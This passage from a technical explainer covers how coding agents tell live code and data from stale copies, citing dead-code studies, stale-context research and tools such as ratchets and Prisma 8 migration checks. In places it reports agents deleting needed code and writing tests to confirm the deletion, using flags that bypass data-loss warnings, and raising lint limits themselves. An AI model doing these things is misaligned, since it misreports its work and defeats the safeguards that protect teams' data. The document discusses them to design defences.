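| Delegating wrappers | Open the function and see what it calls | Which implementation does the work | The wrapper may be the new version or the old one |
| Migration history in the database | Query the history table | Which migrations the tool has recorded | It omits changes that people made by hand |

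### Callers and build files

Execution starts at entry points, such as a program's main function, a web address or a scheduled job. An agent can follow the calls from there and check that the build files include the directory in question. Analysis tools automate this tracing with a call graph, which shows which functions each function can call.

A path in the call graph is fairly good evidence that code can run, but a missing path is much weaker evidence that it can't. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) compared the static analysis tool Joern's results for two Python programs with the functions that ran when the programs were executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern found a path to only 11 of 134 functions. Of the other 123, at least 113 ran in the researchers' tests, and the project's integration script alone ran 86. In Sublist3r,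 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

Most of the missed calls in Sublist3r had the same cause. Its main function puts several search-engine classes in a list and then creates an object from each. In simplified form:

```python
engines = [GoogleSearch, BingSearch]
for engine in engines:
    engine(domain).run()
```

A search for `BingSearch(` finds no call here, although the program uses the class every time. Missing one call can also hide the functions further down the call chain. In asciinema, adding four missing links to the call graph gave paths to 50 of the 113 functions.

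The researchers chose these programs because Joern disagreed with a call graph that people had built by hand, so the error rates are probably higher than usual. They cite milder results for other tools. In a study of 31 Java programs, tools found a median of 88% of real calls, and a Python tool found 49% of the calls observed in 39 projects.

The choice of entry points matters too. Another project, fabric, starts from a command declared in its package metadata, but Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski started from main functions and top-level code. From there, even the handmade graph reached only 1 of fabric's 81 functions.

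A search for callers can also make dead code look live. In LaTeXDraw, for example, a search for `rescaleX` finds calls that never reach the dead version in the `Dot` class.

### How accurate are dead-code detectors?

Precision and recall are useful measures of a dead-code detector. Precision is the share of flagged code that is dead, and recall is the share of dead code that the detector finds.

| Detector | Test material | Precision | Recall |
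|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna, best combination | 39 small JavaScript applications | 82.5% | 97.2% |
| Joern call graph | asciinema | at most 8% | not measured |
| Joern call graph | Sublist3r | at most 21% | not measured |
| GPT-4o, unused code | Short contest programs | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, unreachable code | Short contest programs | 52% | 83% |
| DCE-LLM, unused code | Short contest programs | 94% | 94% |
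| DCE-LLM, unreachable code | Short contest programs | 97% | 96% |
| Code editors' built-in checks, unreachable code | Short contest programs | assumed to be 100% | 6% |

The Joern figures follow from the counts above, because at most 10 of the 123 flagged functions in asciinema and at most 5 of the 24 in Sublist3r can be dead.

*JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) describes Lacuna, which can combine several analysis tools to find dead code. The best combination paired a tool that runs the application with one that analyzes its code, but about one in six of the functions it flagged as dead was in use. The researchers picked this combination from 127 configurations after testing them all on versions of the same to-do list application, so it may do worse on other applications.

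The last five rows come from *DCE-LLM*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to detect dead code. The correct answers for unused code came from existing analysis tools, so the 94% measures agreement with those tools. The researchers planted the unreachable code themselves, using conditions that are always false but hard for such tools to recognize. GPT-4o is now old, and in this test it could not search for callers or run the program, as a current agent could. None of these figures measures how well an agent can detect dead code in a large repository.

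### Logs and coverage

A log entry or a coverage report proves that code ran, which a call graph can't do. But a coverage report from tests can mislead, because a test may call a dead function directly. A production log avoids that problem, though it may miss code that runs rarely, such as an annual tax report.

Sometimes both versions are live. Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, describe how app developers often keep an old call for old phones:

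```java
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= 23) {
    hour = picker.getHour();
} else {
    hour = picker.getCurrentHour();
}
```

On a new phone, only `getHour` runs. An agent that tested the app there and removed the other call as dead code would break the app on older phones.

### Commit history

In the API example, a majority vote among the handlers favors the old format by seven to five. The history gives a different picture:

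| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers with the old format | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Handlers with the new format | 0 | 3 | 5 |

An agent can get these counts from older commits. Running `git log -S` with a piece of text lists the commits that added or removed that text. The new format is spreading, which suggests that new code should use it.

This evidence is weaker in repositories where agents write much of the code, because they may spread an old format by copying it. A commit that converts an existing handler to a format is therefore better evidence that the team intends to adopt it than a new handler written in that format. History also can't show whether a stopped migration is on hold or abandoned, unless somebody recorded the reason.

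`git blame` shows which commit last changed each line, but that commit may only have reformatted it. *AgenticSZZ* (2026) gives some idea of how often the last change isn't the important one. Of the commits that had introduced known bugs, `git blame` led directly to 57.2%, and another 28.0% required a longer search through the history.

### Deprecation marks, wrappers and owners

A deprecation mark is good evidence about what new code should avoid, but weak evidence about whether the old code still runs. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) tracked 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. After the deprecation was announced, the old definition remained for a time in 56.4% of cases, and the old call kept working in 68.6%.

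An old call did not always stop working when its definition was removed. SciPy, a scientific library, removed one function's definition in version 1.8.0, but a compatibility hook kept the old call working. In Gensim, a library for analyzing text, one old call stopped working in version 1.0.0, although its definition stayed until 4.0.0. An agent that checked only whether the definition existed would have been wrong in both cases about whether the call worked.

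Deprecation notices can also be hard to find or incomplete. Only 38 of the 165 changelogs that He and Xiao sampled had a separate section for them. In the Android study by Mahmud and colleagues, about 14% of deprecated items had no recommended replacement and about 28% had more than one. An item marked as deprecated may also have to be kept, like the "deprecated" values in Meta's pipeline.

Opening a delegating wrapper shows which implementation does the work, but a wrapper can point in either direction:

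```python
# Late in a migration: the old name calls the new code
def due_date(order):
    return local_date(order)

# Early in a migration: the new name calls the old code
def local_date(order):
    return due_date(order)
```

In the early version, new code should call `local_date`, but a bug fix belongs in `due_date`, which still does the work.

An ownership file helps an agent identify who may decide which copy is authoritative. But even an accurate file may omit the person in charge of a migration, because it assigns people to files and a migration often crosses several teams' files.

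### The database's migration history

An agent can query the migration history table, such as Prisma's `_prisma_migrations`, to check whether migration 014, which added `full_name`, has run on this database. The table is better evidence than the migration file in the repository, which exists whether or not anyone has run it.

The table omits manual changes and may not record a backfill that someone ran separately. The migration history can also look complete when all the data is gone, as happened to one Railway customer. The agent therefore needs to check the live columns and count rows. It also needs to confirm which database it is connected to, because a correct answer about the development database may be wrong for the live one.

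### Change one copy and see what happens

If the agent still isn't sure which copy runs, it can test this directly in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project with no access to live systems. Consider the three copies of `due_date()` from the earlier example. To test the copy in `billing_old/dates.py`, the agent adds a line that stops the program with a recognizable error:

```python
def due_date(order):
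    raise RuntimeError("billing_old copy ran")
```

It then opens the invoice page. If the page still works, the agent removes the line and makes the same change in `billing/dates.py`:

| Error from `billing_old` | Error from `billing` | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The invoice page uses `billing` |
| Yes | No | The invoice page uses `billing_old` |
| Yes | Yes | The invoice page uses both |
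| No | No | The test didn't reach either copy |

Testing both copies guards against a false result. If the sandbox served a cached version of the page, changing either copy would have no effect, and an agent that tested only `billing_old` would wrongly take this as proof that the copy is unused.

The test covers only one page under one set of settings. It would miss the live copy in `reports/dates.py`, because the invoice page never calls that copy. At Knight Capital, a test on an updated server would have missed the old function that was still active on another server. The result also doesn't show which copy new code should follow.

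Lacuna can also replace the body of a function that seems dead with a small loader, which fetches the original code from a server if anything calls the function. A wrong guess then causes a short delay instead of breaking the application, and a request to the server would show that the function is in use.

### Evidence can expire during a session

An agent's evidence describes the project as it was when the agent looked. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives the example of a shop that offers free shipping above a certain order value. The agent read a settings file that set the threshold at 100. The researchers then lowered it to 50 without telling the agent and asked whether an order of 60 qualified. The agent answered no, because the old value was still in its conversation.

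Users often edit files while an agent is working. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) analyzed a collection of real sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them. Agents also make their own evidence obsolete. *StateTape* (2026) examined the text in agents' context just before 403 edits. Of that text, 73.4% was unnecessary for the edit, and later changes had made 72.3% of the unnecessary text false, so about 53% of the context was stale.

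Tan and colleagues also tested how agents respond to a user's edits. While an agent was fixing a bug, they made a small change to the relevant code that stopped the fix from working, and told the agent that the user had made it. The average success rate of nine models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 7.7 percentage points, with losses ranging from 1.3 to 16.5 points. In a control experiment with seven of the models, harmless edits lowered the average by only 0.1 points, so interruption alone didn't explain the drop. In 63.3% of the failures they examined, the agent had left the conflicting behavior in place.

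These agents may not have been wrong to keep the user's code, since the same person had requested the fix and then made a change that blocked it. The benchmark counts only whether the tests pass at the end, so it gives no credit for pointing out the contradiction. But the result shows that the newest edit isn't always the one to keep, even when it comes from the person in charge.

Rereading a file solves the problem for that file, but a search index may update more slowly. According to *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026), a search just after an edit can return a mixture of old and new information, such as a function's new arguments with its old list of callers. This can be harder to recognize than a completely old result, because the visible part looks current.

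An agent should therefore record which state of the project each piece of evidence describes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a commit identifier isn't enough when there are uncommitted edits, since two agents can start from the same commit and have different files. Three Git commands cover both cases:

```
git rev-parse HEAD                    # the current commit
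git status --short                    # files with uncommitted changes
git hash-object app/users/save.py     # a fingerprint of one file
```

If a fingerprint has changed by the time the agent is ready to edit, it should read the file again.

Some tools provide partial, automatic protection against stale copies. *CORVUS* (2026) fetches the latest version of every relevant file before each reasoning step. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents and found that Claude Code's editing tool refuses to write if the file has changed since the agent read it. The editing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote changes made by another person, as did shell commands in all three agents. When real models controlled the agents, though, the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs because the models reread the file or only added to it.

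### A procedure, applied to the `full_name` column

An agent can combine the evidence in eight steps. The right-hand column applies them to the earlier request to show each user's name on the profile page and let the user edit it. In this example, the migration from `name` to `full_name` has stopped after the code began writing to both columns.

| Step | Result for the display-name request |
|---|---|
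| 1. Decide which questions the task raises | Showing a name depends on which column is current. Saving one depends on what new code should do. The request doesn't include finishing the migration. |
| 2. List the candidates | The columns `name` and `full_name`; the live profile page and `profile_next` |
| 3. Trace what runs | The web address for profiles leads to the live page, and nothing imports `profile_next`. The `greeting` function reads `name`. |
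| 4. Inspect the live data | `full_name` is empty for half the users |
| 5. Look for the team's direction | Migration 014 and the comment in `save_name` favor `full_name`, but nobody has worked on the move for months |
| 6. Test any remaining doubt in a sandbox | An error placed in `profile_next` has no effect, while the same error in the live page appears |
| 7. Look for a change that is right under every remaining answer, and ask if there isn't one | Read `name`, and save through `save_name` |
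| 8. Check that the files haven't changed, then edit and report the evidence | The final reply mentions the unfinished migration |

For step 4, the agent can run a query that only reads data:

```sql
SELECT count(*)         AS users,
       count(name)      AS with_name,
       count(full_name) AS with_full_name,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE name <> full_name) AS different
FROM users;
```

For the four users in the example, the result is 4, 4, 2 and 0. All four have a `name`, two have a `full_name`, and the two columns match wherever both are filled. The new column is incomplete, so the profile page can't rely on it. If the result had been 4, 4, 4 and 0, the agent couldn't have told from the counts whether the team had already switched reads to `full_name`, and would have had to check the code.

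The agent should run this query on the live database, using a read-only account, or on a recent copy. A test database would give the wrong impression because its user records typically have both columns filled.

After step 5, the agent still can't know whether the migration is on hold or abandoned, because the repository contains no record of the team's decision to wait for an audit. It doesn't need to know for this request, since `name` is current either way and `save_name` keeps both columns up to date in case the team resumes the migration.

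If the request were instead to "clean up the users table", the agent should ask before dropping either column. Dropping `name` would destroy data, and dropping `full_name` would undo work the team may want to continue.

### Which parts researchers have tested on agents

None of the studies discussed here tests the whole procedure. The best-tested part is using written rules to settle conflicts, in the experiments by Xu and Wu and by Zhu and colleagues. In both, the researchers knew which version was right and wrote the rule accordingly, so the agent didn't have to find out for itself.

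Some evidence supports gathering information from a running program. *TraceCoder* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to debug code, one of which adds instructions that record what the program does. Removing that agent markedly reduced accuracy. *HAFixAgent* (2025) uses commit history instead, running `git blame` on faulty lines and giving the repair agent information from the commits it finds. Both systems look for the cause of a bug, which is a related but different task from finding the live copy.

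Agents check some facts without prompting. *Ring-0 by Default* tested agents with a false date in a file. The agents ran the `date` command in all 30 runs, and the false date didn't affect their actions. That check is unusually easy, since one familiar command gives the answer. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined real development sessions and found no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation to check code, although agents may sometimes have made the comparison without mentioning it.

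These studies do not test other parts, including ownership files, the database's migration history and the sandbox test with two copies. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a tool that could help with some of this by adding realistic but inactive methods to a project as decoys. Researchers could then measure how often agents edit the decoys with and without a particular check. The decoys would be an imperfect substitute for real leftovers, though, because they have no commit history or former callers.

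### When is it worth checking or asking?

Running all eight steps for every small edit would waste time. A check is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the check:

```
check if  p × C > c

p = chance of a mistake without the check
C = cost of the mistake
c = cost of the check
```

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong copy and a check takes five minutes:

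| | A mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix | A mistake that takes 24 hours to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without a check | 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute | 0.05 × 1,440 = 72 minutes |
| Cost of the check | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision | Skip the check | Check |

The break-even point is a mistake that wastes 100 minutes, assuming the check always catches the mistake. If it catches only half of them, the expected saving for the 24-hour mistake falls to 36 minutes, still well above five.

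The same calculation applies to asking a person, except that *c* also includes the interruption and any time lost while waiting. If *c* is two hours, asking isn't worthwhile for a 5% chance of a 24-hour mistake, but a five-minute check still is. If the check leaves the agent with a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected loss rises to 288 minutes, and asking becomes worthwhile too. When the mistake could destroy data that nobody can restore, *C* has no clear upper limit, so the agent should check first and ask if any doubt remains.

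Jarmak applies a similar principle to diagnosing failed runs. She accepts an automatic label for a minor failure, but if the diagnosis would change a reported result or assign responsibility, she wants a named person to decide. She bases this recommendation on experience and gives no measurement of how well it works.

The estimate of *p* is the weakest part of the calculation. An agent that has mistaken an abandoned copy for the live one may think its chance of error is close to zero, and will then skip the check that would have corrected it. If the team has a record of how often agents have been wrong in similar tasks, that record is a safer basis for *p*.

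*C* is also easy to underestimate. If the agent adds a booking handler that uses the old date format, converting it that afternoon may take 20 minutes. Six months later, other companies' programs may depend on those dates, and the same correction could require its own migration.

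## What can maintainers and tool makers change so that the agent need not guess?

An agent that has to investigate every ambiguity will sometimes skip a check or misread the result. Maintainers can reduce the ambiguity by deleting stale artifacts and stating the direction of each migration in a form a program can check. Tool makers can make their tools stop when a record doesn't match the live system.

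### Deleting code that nobody runs

Maintainers can delete dead copies so that an agent can't edit them. It is hard to prove that a copy is dead, because a call graph alone misses many calls. Meta and Google therefore combine call graphs with records of what code runs.

According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), the company's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) builds a graph of code dependencies and adds information from production logs. It looks for everything that no live code reaches, including groups of functions that only call each other. Suppose a table in the code connects the web address `/photos/` to a function. From the code alone, the function appears to be in use, but if the logs contain no requests to that address, SCARF can delete both the address and the function.

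SCARF also searches for each name as plain text, since a program in another language may mention a database table only by name. Engineers review most proposed deletions, but SCARF merges some without review in languages where Meta trusts the analysis. Some wrong deletions have reached production. Meta reports more than 100 million deleted lines over five years, but *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a paper on the same system, gives 104 million for "the last year alone", so the period is unclear.

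Google's equivalent is Sensenmann, which finds libraries that no program includes, then programs that nobody has run for a long time (Norman, 2023). Test runs don't count as use, because otherwise every unused library with automated tests would appear to be in use. Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Engineers can put exceptions on a blocklist, such as sample code or programs that run where Google can't log them. Norman says feedback is still more often negative than positive, partly because people dislike automated requests to delete their work.

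Without such precautions, a tool may delete code that looks unused but is still needed. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) tested three programs that strip unused code from Java software. Each kept only four of the six necessary classes that the software chose and loaded while running.

Few teams have Google's central logs or its single build system, and Norman accepts that the investment won't make sense everywhere. A small team can add a log line to a suspect function, wait long enough for any yearly job to run, and then delete the function if nothing has called it. Version control keeps the old code in case the team was wrong.

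### Old feature flags

A feature flag lets a company turn a feature on or off without releasing new code. Once the feature is on for everyone, the code for the "off" setting is usually dead, as in this simplified example:

```java
// Before
if (experiments.isTreated(NEW_RECEIPT)) {
    showNewReceipt();
} else {
    showOldReceipt();
}

// After
showNewReceipt();
```

Uber's Piranha makes this edit automatically, given the flag's name, its final setting and its owner. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that it had removed about 2,000 flags. Piranha treats a flag as stale if nobody has changed its setting for a period such as eight weeks, then sends the proposed deletion to the flag's author. The author's review matters because some flags are emergency switches that can stay on for years, and deleting one would leave staff unable to turn off a faulty feature.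 A later version works across several programming languages and deleted 210,000 lines of stale code at Uber, according to *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024).

Piranha's fixed rules didn't suit the delivery company DoorDash, where the code for one flag is typically spread over several files. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how DoorDash uses agents instead. An agent first looks up the live setting in the company's flag system, because the default in the code may differ. An engineer confirms the setting, and another agent then removes the flag in a separate working copy, runs the tests and opens a pull request.

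Engineers accepted 31 of 50 such pull requests as they were and 14 after small revisions. An engineer had to do substantial work on the other five, in each case because the agent had missed part of a long chain of calls. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of them. The average cost was $4.79, so removing all 1,659 flags that were stale in May 2026 would cost about $8,000 in model charges, plus the engineers' time. All 50 flags came from one company's Kotlin code.

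### Agents that have to find the dead code themselves

Agents do much worse when nobody tells them what to delete. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it broke at least one test file. Agents had to remove the obsolete code and get every test to pass. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23% of the 200 tasks, although it deleted an average of 76% of the lines it should have.

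Some deletions did damage. In the 113 tasks where some test files still passed at the start, agents made at least one of those files fail in 115 of 791 runs, or about 15%. In one run, the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. Its own test passed, but one of the project's tests failed.

The benchmark is harder than DoorDash's task, partly because the obsolete code averaged 257 lines in 16 files and the researchers removed the commit history, which an agent could normally consult. But the leftovers broke tests, which made them easier to notice than the many real ones that cause no visible problem. Telling agents which files contained obsolete code helped one of three models considerably and the others little or not at all.

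The researchers also replaced the cleanup request with a general request to repair the program, and the share of obsolete lines that agents deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. A team that wants leftovers removed should therefore say so explicitly. The DoorDash results also suggest choosing the target from live records and leaving only the editing to the agent.

### A count that may only fall

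A team can't delete the old version while a migration is under way, but it can make the direction of the change clear. Many written rules fail to do this. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a program may import which. At least 33 were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. One file banned the interface library MUI, which the project was removing but still imported in 132 places. That number later fell to 74. In another project, all 21 imports of a banned legacy package remained. They recommend that such rules state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

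A ratchet does this automatically. It records how often each file uses the old pattern and rejects any change that raises the number. For the API that is moving from `03/04/2026` to `2026-04-03`, the record might include these lines:

```
bookings/create.py    old-date-format    1
bookings/list.py      old-date-format    1
```

If an agent adds `bookings/cancel.py` and copies the old format from neighboring files, the check fails because the new file has no entry and its limit is therefore zero. The error message can include an instruction to use the new format. When somebody converts an old handler, its limit falls to zero too.

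The software company Notion uses this method with ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code. Sardesai and Teton-Landis say in *How we evolve code* that developers had tended to ignore warnings, so a new violation now blocks the change. *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a similar feature built into ESLint itself. *check ratchet*, a script from the Perfetto project, keeps a count across the codebase instead of one for each file.

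Counting old uses in each file misses a new one if the agent removes another from the same file. Moving a file can trigger a false alarm because the record still contains the old path. An agent can also raise the limit itself with one ESLint command that records all current violations as acceptable. Notion requires approval for any increase, and Abramov (2025) recommends that a person review each exception.

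Sardesai and Teton-Landis credit the ratchet with many completed migrations but give no figures. The ratchet may have little to prevent in some projects, since Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 commits that touched code covered by a rule. But those projects already had written rules, and agents may copy old code more often in projects without them.

### What happens when a program enforces the rules?

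*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in an instruction file into checks that can block a command or report a violation while the agent is working. In a test on 300 programming tasks, 88.3% of the final patches made with these checks broke no rule that the checks could detect, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written file. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with the checks (57.3%) than without them (53.0%).

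The first comparison somewhat favors ContextCov, because the same checks guided the agent and scored the result. The checks also make mistakes. When people reviewed 384 reported violations, they found that 83% were correct. ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" makes it block three other package managers everywhere in the project.

Enforcement also makes a stale rule more powerful. If the API's instruction file still requires the old date format, the check will reject correct code. Sharma argues that this is useful because it forces somebody to fix the rule. That may work when a developer is watching, but an unattended agent could simply rewrite its code in the old format.

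### Frozen directories and recorded decisions

A team can also freeze a legacy directory with a check that runs before a change merges:

```
if git diff --no-renames --diff-filter=AM --name-only main...HEAD |
   grep -q '^api_v1/'; then
    echo "api_v1/ is frozen. Add new handlers to api_v2/."
    exit 1
fi
```

This check rejects new and modified files in `api_v1/` but still lets people delete them. Running it on a shared server is safer than making the files read-only on the agent's machine, where the agent may be able to change the permissions. The closest evidence comes from ContextCov, whose checks include structural rules about where files may go, and none of its final patches still broke such a rule. A freeze also blocks bug fixes, so it is better suited to a directory of code that nobody runs than to one that still serves customers.

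A design decision record explains choices that the code can't show. For the stalled rename from `name` to `full_name`, it could be very short:

```
Decision:  move users.name to users.full_name
Status:    on hold until the accounts audit ends
For now:   read name, and save through save_name
Don't:     drop either column
Ask:       the accounts team
Review by: 1 June
```

A record of the migration's status, with a review date, would let the agent see that the migration is on hold and not abandoned. The record can go stale too, so an automatic check could fail after the review date until somebody confirms or updates the record.

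### Checking the paths and commands in instruction files

A program can easily test whether a path in an instruction file exists, but a simple test raises too many false alarms. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of paths and couldn't find 2,182 of them. In a sample of the missing ones, only 42% were real errors. The others were placeholders, files generated later, or text that wasn't a path in the repository.

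The results were much better for paths that existed when someone wrote the line but had since disappeared. Of the 32 such cases in the sample, 30 were real errors. A team could run the check whenever a commit moves or deletes a file, searching the instruction files for the old path. Developers are also most likely to fix a stale path at that point. They fixed 61% of stale paths, usually in the commit that moved the code, while the unfixed ones had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

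A scheduled job can run each documented command and check its exit status, which would have caught pyflow's outdated test command. The job must skip commands with lasting effects, such as publishing a release. When a check fails, somebody should correct the line rather than delete it, because deleting it left agents to rediscover the right path or command.

### Migrations that declare where they start

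These measures cover the repository but not the live database. Version 8 of Prisma, the database tool involved in the July 2026 data loss, tries to prevent a migration from running on a database in an unexpected state. Hartington and Madden and Madden describe the process:

1. Prisma converts the schema file into a list of every table and column the application expects. It computes a hash, a short code that identifies this version.
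2. The database carries a marker that records which version it currently matches.
3. Each migration declares the version it starts from and the version it produces.
4. Before changing anything, Prisma compares the marker with the migration's starting version and stops if they differ.
5. Each operation has a check before and after it. To add a `phone` column, Prisma first confirms that the column is missing, then adds it, then confirms that it exists. If the column is already there, Prisma skips the operation, so a failed migration is safe to run again.

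On the recipe website, a migration that adds comments might start from version A, which has `Recipe` and `User`, and produce version B, which also has `Comment`. The migration would run only on a database marked A.

Prisma 8 plans a new migration by comparing two versions of the schema list, without connecting to a database. It needs no shadow database, so nobody can mistakenly enter a live database's address where the shadow database's address would go. Prisma 8 also removes the reset command.

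Both articles come from Prisma, and neither reports a trial with agents. Madden says that a wrong connection address leads to a refusal, but it can't always do so, because the marker identifies a schema version and not a particular database. If the development and live databases are both at version A, the migration will run on either.

The example checks in the two articles also concern structure, not data. Before dropping `name` from the half-migrated `users` table, a check that the column exists would pass, although `name` holds the only copy of Ada's and Ben's names. The team would need a check on the rows as well:

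```sql
SELECT NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM users
    WHERE name IS NOT NULL AND full_name IS NULL
);
```

Switching has a cost of its own, because version 8 still lacks some features of version 7.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Older versions of Prisma warned users before destroying data, but the message also contained the way around it:

```
Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings
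```

Madden argues that a person may stop to think about the words "data loss", while an agent reads error messages to learn how to finish its task, and this one contains a command that will succeed. In an unattended run, he adds, nobody else sees the warning. He supports this explanation with an incident rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with how agents work.

Prisma had already tightened its older design. Version 6.5 stopped offering to reset a database, and when version 6.15 detects an agent, it blocks the most destructive commands until a person consents. In version 8, if `db update` would destroy data in an unattended run, it stops and lists the destructive operations. The flag `-y` approves only those operations, which makes it narrower than the old flag, but an agent can still use it. The agent can also remove a table from the schema file and then apply the change, unless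 somebody reviews the file first.

An agent with the database password doesn't need Prisma at all:

```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c 'DROP TABLE "Recipe"'
```

This command connects directly to the database, so no marker or check applies. Prisma can report afterward that the database no longer matches its expected version, but by then the recipes are gone. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process that holds such a password.

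### Limiting what a mistake can destroy

Protection against that kind of mistake has to come from outside the migration tool. The usual measures cover different dangers:

| Measure | If a command wipes the tables | If a command deletes the database server |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Blocks it | No effect |
| Cloud account that can't delete resources | No effect | Blocks it |
| Deletion protection, a setting at the hosting company | No effect | Blocks it until someone turns the setting off |
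| Shared remote state for Terraform | No effect | Removes one cause, a state file left on another computer |
| Backups under a separate account | The team can restore the data | The team can restore the data |

With shared remote state, every computer reads the same Terraform state file, which is stored online. This would have prevented the duplicates at DataTalks.Club, but it wouldn't have made `terraform destroy` safe.

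Deletion protection is useful only if the agent lacks permission to turn it off. Backups need similar protection, as the missing snapshots at DataTalks.Club showed. A team should keep several older backups where the agent cannot access them, and practice restoring one.

An agent with a read-only account can write a migration to repair a schema, but a person or another service has to run it. In July 2026, Madden announced plans for such a service for databases that Prisma hosts. The agent would hold only a token for requesting a migration, and the service would back up the database immediately before running the migration. An agent could still request a harmful migration, but the team would have a fresh copy of the data.
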